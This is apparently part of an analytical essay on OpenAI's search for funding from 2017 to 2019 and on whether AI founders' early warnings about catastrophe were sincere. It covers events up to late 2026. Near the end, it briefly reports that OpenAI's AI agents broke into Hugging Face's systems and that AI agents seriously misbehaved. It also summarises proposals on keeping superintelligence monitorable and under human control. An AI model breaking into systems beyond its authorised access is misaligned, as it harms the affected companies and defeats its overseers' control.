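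## OpenAI's search for money, 2017 to 2019

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating for more independence from Google, OpenAI was independent but running short of money. OpenAI has since said that, as a nonprofit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By the summer of 2017, its founders thought they would need billions.

### Why computing power meant capital

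In an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, Sutskever argued that neural networks had been the right idea all along and that earlier researchers had failed because their computers were too slow. OpenAI (2024) published the email to answer Musk's lawsuit. He wrote that breakthroughs consistently came from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, since people lose track of longer experiments. Hardware speed therefore limited what anyone could discover, and a laboratory with slow computers would not reach AGI however clever its staff. Several key ideas were still missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they could run large enough experiments.

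OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He believed OpenAI would have to increase its spending exponentially every year, but that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI. He thought there might be a real chance of "waking up to AGI" in as little as four years if somebody had the right algorithm by then, and he allowed another two to four years for finding it. In the same email he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which it was not, so the urgency rested partly on overly optimistic forecasts.

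He then listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results every year, more GPUs, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None of these is about safety. He may have taken safety for granted, since Amodei's small team was already working on it. He connected the list to safety at the end of the email, writing that with enough funding OpenAI could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". If the outcome for humanity depends on who builds AGI first, raising money becomes a way of protecting humanity. From then on, the founders could cite the same fear of AGI as a reason both to be cautious and to raise money.

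Musk agreed that OpenAI might have to change. On 21 July he forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI, and Brockman replied with a three-stage plan. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later become a government project. The last stage suggests that Brockman was not thinking only of profit, although he put question marks in place of its date.

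### Who would control the AGI

On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk told his colleagues that evening that it was time for OpenAI's next step. The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over the for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and OpenAI and later joined its board, talked to Brockman and Sutskever in late August and wrote to Musk about what they wanted. Their only non-negotiable demand was "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". They could accept Musk's control for the first two or three years if the agreement guaranteed that power would be distributed afterwards. Brockman was leaning towards equal shares, and both men wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start.

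Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the equity, the chief executive job, and initial control of the company. He expected his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter once the board had grown to 16. In mid-September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose besides profit. The founders called it a "B-corp".

OpenAI published notes of a call that month in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to the notes, Musk wanted to change the structure without losing the "moral high ground". Sutskever disliked the idea of an ordinary company beside the nonprofit, because it would not be "beholden" to anything. He suggested giving the new company a mission "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" means existential risk. He was talking privately to people who already agreed with him, and he used the risk of extinction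 to argue for a restriction on a company in which he expected to own shares. That is strong evidence that he meant it, even though OpenAI released the notes in its own defence.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they could not accept his terms. They wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended, and that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and so thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do so. They offered to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if he would work with them on other terms.

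They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their own decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared this to the attitude of experts who ignore AI safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

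Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But he had at most a mild preference for it. According to Brockman's notes of 6 November, Altman told his two colleagues that they should "figure out the b-corp" if they were not going to be happy with the nonprofit.

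Refusing Musk's terms put OpenAI's survival at risk because he was its largest donor. According to Brockman's notes, Musk estimated that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash. The other founders may have accepted that risk for the sake of safety, or at least to keep one man from controlling a dangerous technology. They could also expect more equity and power for themselves without Musk's terms, and Brockman was thinking about both.

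### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes throughout the quarrel, and Musk's lawyers obtained them for the lawsuit. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the best-known entry to September 2017. In it Brockman wrote of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November, under the heading "our plan", he wrote, "It would be nice to be making the billions". The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes an August entry in which he weighed money against the mission to benefit humanity.

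In the September email, the hope of profit had made Brockman and Sutskever too ready to accept Musk's control, but in these journal entries it is also a reason to escape from Musk. Both can be true of Brockman in the same month. When Musk's lawyers questioned him before the trial, he said that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows lawsuits over AI.

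Brockman already had a financial interest by then, although OpenAI had no shares. *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* in The Indian Express reports that in 2017 Altman gave him a stake, worth $10 million at the time, in Altman's family office, which manages Altman's private fortune. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Brockman also held shares in Cerebras, a chip start-up that he wanted OpenAI to buy or merge with. He had planned to donate $100,000 to the nonprofit but never did.

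The entry for 6 November is more ambiguous. Brockman wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The judge held, in an order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, that a jury could take his notes as a sign that he intended to deceive Musk. The longer text that OpenAI published supports a kinder reading, that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. He was considering converting the nonprofit without Musk, but wrote in the same entry that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also recorded Sutskever's view that they should try to make the nonprofit work, and admitted that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him.

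Brockman hardly mentions fear of AI in the published excerpts of his journal. Both sides chose the excerpts for a case about promises and money, so the omission is little evidence of what he feared. His emails are more useful. On 31 January 2018, when Musk was arguing that OpenAI would fail unless it changed course, Brockman sent him a plan for expansion. He reported that donors had some appetite for supporting OpenAI, but that there was a "very large appetite for investments". The founders had also considered raising $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency to the public, an idea that Musk first accepted and then rejected.

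Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also wrote that OpenAI should make clear that it was not willing to destroy the world in a last-minute race.

That email is the best evidence that concern and ambition had become mixed. Brockman wrote privately about everyone dying, and in the same paragraph he treated a reputation for caring about it as something that would help OpenAI grow. A reader can believe that he was worried and still give less weight to what OpenAI published afterwards, because he already knew such statements were useful.

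Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, ten weeks after Brockman's email. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, said OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The quarrel with Musk had been about concentration of power.

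OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Few companies have promised in writing to stop competing when they have the most to gain. The promise follows from what Brockman had told Musk in private about a last-minute race.

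The promise required nothing of OpenAI in 2018, however, because nobody was close to AGI. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival shared its values. DeepMind was the project most likely to get ahead, and Sutskever and Brockman had written seven months before the Charter that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so they might well have concluded that the promise did not apply to him. The Charter also named nobody outside OpenAI who could hold it to the promise, whereas DeepMind's founders had at least asked for a contract with a second party.

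The Charter also said that OpenAI would need "substantial resources", that it had to be at the leading edge of AI because safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that it expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons. The idea of publishing less was not new, since Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. It would also have suited a company that planned to sell its models.

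### GPT-2

Ten months later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI held back a model for the first time. It announced GPT-2 but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. GPT-2 was a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), which was large for its time, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages. It could continue almost any opening with several fairly coherent paragraphs. Amodei and Sutskever were among its makers.

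OpenAI said it withheld the model because people could misuse it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. These harms fall far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and hoped other laboratories would start to discuss when to withhold a model.

Many researchers thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown the system to journalists in advance, and newspapers reported that its creators considered it too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing it. The timing also suited OpenAI, which announced its for-profit company less than four weeks later. Investors who heard that its text generator was too dangerous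 for the public could easily conclude that it was valuable. Ng would later make this argument about warnings in general.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By August two graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, so holding the model back had delayed imitators by six months at most. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72. This suggests that releasing the full model added little danger.

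Sceptics are right that the feared harm did not arrive. But if OpenAI had wanted only attention, it could have released all of GPT-2 after the headlines. Instead it spent nine months on partnerships to study detection and misuse. The staged release lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers, on whom it depended for recruits, but no revenue, because it had nothing to sell. Sutskever's 2016 email shows that the policy was older than the need for investors. No private record from early 2019 shows what the founders hoped the announcement would do for their fundraising.

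### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. Investors in the first round, who included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures, could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

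Suppose an investor puts in $10 million. The cap is 100 times that, or $1 billion. If the investor's share yields $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the other $500 million goes to the nonprofit. The cap therefore matters only if the company succeeds on a scale that very few companies ever reach. Thiel and DeepMind's other early investors made a return of 5,000 percent, about 51 times their money, and would have kept all of it under OpenAI's cap.

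Critics laughed at a cap as high as 100 times the investment. Brockman defended it by saying that an AGI would create far more value than any existing company. If he believed that, the cap was a real sacrifice on behalf of the public, because the nonprofit would receive all returns above it. Someone who didn't expect returns that large would have given up almost nothing by agreeing to it. The cap is therefore good evidence of a willingness to sacrifice only in people who expected to build AGI, as Brockman and Sutskever plainly did.

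Other terms did more for safety. Everyone who joined or invested signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit. Only a minority of the board could hold shares, and only members without shares could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The board could also "cancel all equity if needed for safety", according to a draft reply that OpenAI wrote in October 2022, when Musk complained about the new structure, and later published.

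Despite these terms, OpenAI gave up a safeguard Altman had proposed in June 2015, when he wanted to pay researchers in Y Combinator shares instead of shares in their own lab. From 2019, OpenAI's staff held equity in OpenAI, and Brockman's stake grew to nearly $30 billion.

The founders had a serious argument for the change, but it holds only if OpenAI had to build AGI at the frontier. In November 2017 Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need up to $150 million for 2018 alone, more than the nonprofit is known to have raised from all its donors, and Google could spend many times that. Donors had refused to provide billions, and Musk thought they would "run to the hills". But OpenAI could have stayed small and worked on safety, as MIRI did, or published research that larger laboratories could use, as Amodei's team was already doing. The founders had rejected these alternatives in the Charter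 before investors asked them to.

### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI on 22 July 2019. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling new AI technology. OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead.

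The founders had been much more wary of Microsoft in 2016. That September it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote its software. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, Altman said he had reacted the same way, and Microsoft dropped the condition. By 2019 Musk had left and OpenAI needed far more computing, and it accepted a larger commercial role for Microsoft than the one it had refused in 2016.

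Microsoft could profit only from OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the technology had become AGI. DeepMind's founders had also tried to keep AGI out of their buyer's control, through a board that Google never let them establish properly. OpenAI was in a stronger position, because Microsoft had bought a share of its profits and not the company. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers to train its models, so it had less freedom than its bylaws suggested.

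Among the documents of these years, the Microsoft deal is the weakest evidence of whether the founders feared a catastrophe, because people who feared one and people who only wanted to win would both have taken the money. The deal does show that concern about safety had to compete with commercial interests, since after July 2019 any pause or delay for safety would also disappoint a partner that had invested $1 billion.

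### The end of the cap and the departure of Amodei

OpenAI dropped the cap once the company was valuable enough for it to matter. In May 2025, when OpenAI was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman told staff that the structure had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Investors were also pressing for ordinary shares, and SoftBank had made part of its investment depend on the change. OpenAI completed the conversion that October, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports.

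The for-profit business is now a public benefit corporation, the kind of company Musk had registered in 2017. The nonprofit still controls it, and in January 2026 OpenAI put the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. In exchange for that stake, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all returns above the cap. Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) put the value of the whole company at $852 billion. The founders had promised to limit private returns if AGI made them vast, and they withdrew the promise once vast returns had become plausible. They may have been sincere in 2019 and found the promise too expensive six years later.

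Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, along with several people who had worked with him on safety and language models, including Chris Olah, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that he and his colleagues had their own view of how to develop powerful models carefully, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you can pursue your own. He denied the common assumption that they left over the Microsoft deal, and pointed out that he had helped to build GPT-3 and to commercialise it.

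He sacrificed a senior post at the leading laboratory of its kind and gained a founder's shares and control of a new one. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of OpenAI's first donors, also invested.

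## How the early record has been used and disputed since 2023

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat in the chair, quoted a sentence from Altman's 2015 blog posts, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his was, and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

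Altman's post is about machines that might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, and it does not mention jobs. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman did not tell the senator this and talked about employment instead. He expected AI to have a significant effect on jobs that was hard to predict. He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", and thought it was good at tasks, not whole jobs. Christina Montgomery of IBM then described her company's retraining schemes. The third witness, Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising the AI industry, also answered on jobs, but added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

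When Blumenthal let him reply, Altman said he feared most that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and added, "It's why we started the company." He said that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in this exchange, though he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

An executive trying to frighten senators into passing rules would probably have taken this chance. But Altman also had reason to reassure them. OpenAI was selling GPT-4, and senators who thought it might kill people would have wanted to restrict it at once. He was asking instead for licences above some threshold of capability. A founder who wanted rules for future systems without alarm about current ones would have given much the same answer, whether or not he still believed what he had written in 2015.

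Marcus used the early record against OpenAI in his opening statement. He quoted the 2015 founding announcement, which promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and told the senators that OpenAI was now largely beholden to Microsoft and that "missions drift". Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". The early documents support an explanation favorable to Altman, since he had asked for regulation before he had an AI company.

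### The argument from the record

Spelled out, the defence of the founders has two premises, a conclusion about the past and a conclusion about the present:

1. The founders warned of a catastrophe years before their companies made money.
2. They had little to gain from warning people then.
3. So they were really worried.
4. So their warnings since 2023 express the same worry and are not a business strategy.

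People who cite the early record often make only the limited claim that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell their products. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, argues this in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* by going through her own life year by year. In 2009 she stayed with people in California who worried about AI, and counted about twenty of them locally. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, was 5%. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the proceedings on openparliament.ca.

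Grace and Krueger are right about the history, and the charge that executives invented the danger is false. But executives could still have adopted an existing idea to help sell their products. Only the founders' own writing, such as Legg's thesis and Altman's posts, can show what they thought.

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also point out that people without any corporate incentive were warning about AI years before the companies existed. They write that they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI began that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems larger. Yudkowsky and Soares have no wish to make these men look good, so their account is decent evidence, though written years later, that all three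 went ahead against advice. It is equally good evidence that all three had heard the case for catastrophe from its most committed advocates before much money was involved.

The founders now make the argument themselves. At Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said he and his colleagues had been thinking about the risks "since at least the start of DeepMind 15 years ago". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) links to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and notes that he was working on the risks in 2016, long before he founded Anthropic. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and soon realized that AI would also bring serious risks.

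According to the documents, Amodei was arguing with Yudkowsky about AI risk in October 2013, when he was still a biophysicist, which is earlier than he says his interest began. If he were embellishing his past, he would have used the earlier date, unless he thought that a meeting at MIRI would put his readers off. Hassabis's version is harder to check. He told the Davos audience about a technology that bad actors could use for harm, but Legg wrote most of what survives from DeepMind's early circle, and he mainly feared a machine that nobody controlled.

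The claim that the founders warned early holds for Legg and Altman, but less well for Hassabis, who left few documents, and for Amodei, whose early public warnings were mild.

### What an early warning was worth

Critics such as Ng and Hao mostly dispute that the founders had little to gain, since talking about AI's dangers could already bring attention, investors and recruits.

The reward grew over time, and Grace's diary gives some idea of how fast. In 2009, the twenty Californians in her diary could offer a worried scientist friendship and perhaps a small prize. By 2015 she noticed more people, and more prominent ones, at conferences on AI safety. Altmetric, a company that counts mentions of research, ranked her survey the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. Altman's posts could therefore bring him a larger reward than Legg's Halloween lecture could bring Legg.

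A made-up example shows how strongly an early warning can suggest that a founder is sincere. Imagine 200 AI lab founders, half of them sincerely worried about catastrophe and half of them opportunists who talk about danger only when it benefits them. Suppose 60% of the sincere founders would have warned people early, since some worried people keep quiet, but only 10% of the opportunists would have. Then 60 sincere founders and 10 opportunists give early warnings. If all we know about a founder is that he warned early, the chance that he is sincere is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

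Now suppose that early warnings also benefited the founders who gave them, so that 40% of the opportunists would have warned. The warners would then be 60 sincere founders and 40 opportunists, and the chance that a warner was sincere would fall to 60%, not much better than the even odds we began with. If opportunists were just as likely to warn as sincere founders, the early documents would be no evidence of motive.

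Starting assumptions matter as well. A reader who thinks only one founder in five is sincere would end up 60% confident in Altman's sincerity with the first set of figures and 27% confident with the second. Two people can therefore read the same blog post, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether he is sincere.

A founder's repeated warnings add little evidence that he is sincere, because an opportunist who profited from his first warning would repeat it. A sacrifice is stronger evidence. Suppose that 30% of the same 60 sincere warners, but only 10% of the 40 opportunists, would turn down a higher bid for their company to get an ethics board. That leaves 18 sincere founders and 4 opportunists, so the chance of sincerity rises to 82%. DeepMind's sale is therefore stronger evidence than Altman's posts, although its founders also stood to keep control through the board. Opportunists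 might have wanted that control too, and if enough of them did, the 10% estimate is too low.

### Zuckerberg's reassurances

Mark Zuckerberg's example suggests that a stake in AI is not enough to make people exaggerate its dangers. In 2016 he ran a very profitable company with one of the world's leading AI laboratories, while OpenAI was a few months old and funded by donations, yet he played the danger down. His remarks appear in one of the emails from Musk's lawsuit, in which a New York Times employee asked for Musk's reaction to them on 27 April 2016. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that a huge danger from AI seemed farfetched and much less likely than disasters caused by disease or violence. At a conference for Facebook's developers that month, he had urged people to "Choose hope over fear." Musk replied that powerful technologies can do both good and harm, and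 that this was why he and his colleagues had created OpenAI.

The comparison refutes a simple theory of motive, but it is consistent with a better one, that founders talked about AI in ways that suited their companies' needs. Facebook already had customers and engineers, and it needed the public to feel comfortable with its products and governments to leave it alone, so reassurance suited it. OpenAI had no customers and was competing for recruits with companies that could pay several times as much, so it benefited from a mission to save humanity. DeepMind fits the same pattern, since its founders talked about AI much more reassuringly once Google owned the company. Zuckerberg and Altman may also have meant what they said.

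He has at least been consistent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) described him and LeCun as the strongest voices against fears of extinction among the major AI companies, and LeCun called those fears "complete B.S." LeCun has held that view in several jobs and argues for it on scientific grounds, so few people attribute it to his salary. Critics of the warnings could likewise avoid attributing Legg's fear to financial interest, since he held it before his company existed.

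### People who found such laboratories

Another objection accepts that the founders were sincere, but holds that any founder of an AGI company, even a ruthless one, would probably have had early fears. Nobody starts such a company without thinking that AGI is possible and would change the world, and a person who thinks that has probably wondered how it might go wrong. Similar selection may occur inside the companies. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". People who think AI is an ordinary product may be less likely to join Anthropic, or to stay long enough to become senior.

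This makes outright lying less likely, but it also weakens the case for the founders' good intentions. Grace, Yudkowsky and Soares shared the founders' belief in powerful AI at about the same time but did not start companies to build it, so fear cannot be what set the founders apart. The founders were more confident that they would handle AI better than others, or more ambitious, or both. The early documents are much less informative about their confidence and ambition than about their fear.

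The filter also makes the founders' alarm poor evidence that the danger is real, since the people who were not alarmed went into other work. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly reply that questions about motive "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave", so anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to study AI.

### Altman from 2015 to 2026

A founder who was sincerely worried about the risk could later have stopped worrying. Altman was 29 when he wrote his posts and 38 when he testified, and in between he became chief executive of a company backed by Microsoft. If one in five of the sincere founders in the illustration had stopped worrying by 2023, the 86% would fall to 69% and the 60% to 48%.

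Altman's proposals had changed little by 2023. In 2015 he had wanted a new agency to monitor AI companies and impose safeguards beyond some checkpoint. In May 2023 he asked senators for much the same thing, and also for licences. Later that month he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed on OpenAI's blog an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave smaller developers alone. OpenAI was by then the best-known company in the field, so these rules would have applied to it, unlike those Altman had proposed in 2015.

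In 2025 Sam Altman asked the Senate for light regulation that would not slow OpenAI down. The company was raising enormous sums by then, and the US government was hostile to regulating AI, so he had reasons to change his tone even if his views had not changed. But nobody would have predicted that testimony from his 2015 posts.

Altman returned to warning about AI in September 2026, when he and other leaders of OpenAI said it was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase, Curi and colleagues report. When Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, Altman agreed and promised independent evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

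On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the system is doing. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

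The thresholds resemble the 2015 checkpoint, but the ceiling on intelligence is new and goes further than what Altman asked for before he had a laboratory. He asks less of governments, however. In 2015 he wanted them to act, whereas he and Brockman now call for standards shared by AI developers, without naming a law or regulator. They leave "society" to decide how intelligent machines should become, but don't explain how it would do so. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", because he loves technological acceleration. He had similarly introduced his 2015 proposals as an exception to his usual dislike of regulation.

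OpenAI also points to its decision in September 2026 to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Two months earlier, its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many firms would stop after an accident like that, whatever their founders had believed eleven years earlier, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI was alarmed in 2026 than that its founders' fear had lasted since 2015.

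### Amodei's growing alarm

Amodei's views have changed more than Altman's, mostly toward greater concern. In 2017 he called catastrophe a tail risk and said he was not trying to delay AI. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei still said he was not a doomer and still thought he could not slow down. When Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, who was chairing, told him, "Well, you could just slow down," he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The competition would then be between him and Demis Hassabis, he said, and he was confident they could work it out.

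In June Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which went beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said he had become convinced of this in "the last few months", and his reasons were new. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and AI agents had seriously misbehaved, above all in the attack on Hugging Face.

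That explanation matters for the defence of the founders because Amodei bases his call for a slowdown on events that other people can examine, not on what he believed in 2016. His early papers are still useful for judging whether he is the sort of person who would invent a worry, but they cannot justify this one.

Ng's theory that people who win attention with mild warnings go on to give stronger ones fits Amodei better in 2026 than it did in 2017. The simpler explanation that AI systems became more dangerous also fits him better. Both the rewards for warning and the evidence of danger grew that summer, so we can't tell from his rising alarm alone which of them caused it.

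The suspicion was strongest around Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. In early September Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios answered that influential people had voiced such views for years, and cited estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, Musk and Amodei. Amodei's figure dates from 2025, when Anthropic already had large revenues, and Musk owns a competing laboratory, so the estimate from Hinton, who left Google in 2023, is the best evidence of the three. The post would also be strange marketing, because prospective shareholders would learn from it that the company has not solved its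 hardest problem.

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company would postpone the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects would continue, which would make up some of the lost time.

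This is a kind of sacrifice mostly missing from Amodei's early years. He had said in Davos that he could not slow down while adversaries kept going, and ten months later he did so for a few weeks without any agreement. Sceptics can reply that he waited until shareholders had invested, and that slowing down is not much of a sacrifice. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race costing billions to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. A training run is the most expensive stage of building a model, so postponing one also postpones that spending. Six weeks of delay is a modest sacrifice either way, but Anthropic made it while OpenAI and Google were free to continue.

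Amodei's confidence that careful people can make AI turn out well has hardly changed since 2017. In the November essay he says the risk of disaster depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. If Amodei used fear purely to sell, he would have little reason to keep weakening it with such optimism.

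### Hassabis and Legg under Google

Since 2013, Hassabis has consistently held that somebody outside the laboratory should have a say. He first sought a board for DeepMind alone, then one that several companies would share. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models across the industry. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that other AI leaders endorsed the plan, though in August the companies still had no formal agreement to slow down. Google can accept an industry body much more easily than the earlier boards, which would have limited Google in particular, because it would also limit Google's competitors.

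At Davos he said "a slightly slower pace" than he expected might be good, so that society could adjust, but that it would require coordination. He thought the technical problem of safety was very tractable if researchers had enough time, but that competing projects might deprive them of it. In the same conversation he was pleased that DeepMind was getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly" into Google's products. Both remarks could be sincere, since a person who thinks that nobody can safely slow down alone would go fast and ask for a rule that slows everybody. A person who only wants to look responsible would do the same.

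In September, after stepping back from running DeepMind, Hassabis supported Amodei's call. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists him with Altman and Musk among the call's backers. He reports that some people read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy, and others as a plan far too weak for the danger.

As before, Legg has said less in public, though he has less reason to keep quiet now that the arms race he feared in 2011 has arrived. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as telling Axios in 2025 that AI is very powerful and "can and should be regulated". His comment was mild, but it differed from that of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be "missing out".

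### From a sincere fear to a good rule

Even if every founder meant every warning, it would not follow that the rules they ask for would make anyone safer. A frightened person can propose a useless rule, or one that happens to protect his company, without realizing it. Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers wanted, is an argument about the law itself, so the founders' sincerity does not answer it.

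Fortune (2023) reported that some experts thought talk of extinction was counterproductive while AI was already spreading misinformation and bias, and that others thought executives were deliberately using it to distract people from those harms. Altman's 2015 posts are fair evidence against the second claim, because he wrote them before his products could cause any such harm. The posts don't settle the first claim, because senators who spend time on superintelligence have less for fake news, whatever the witness intended.

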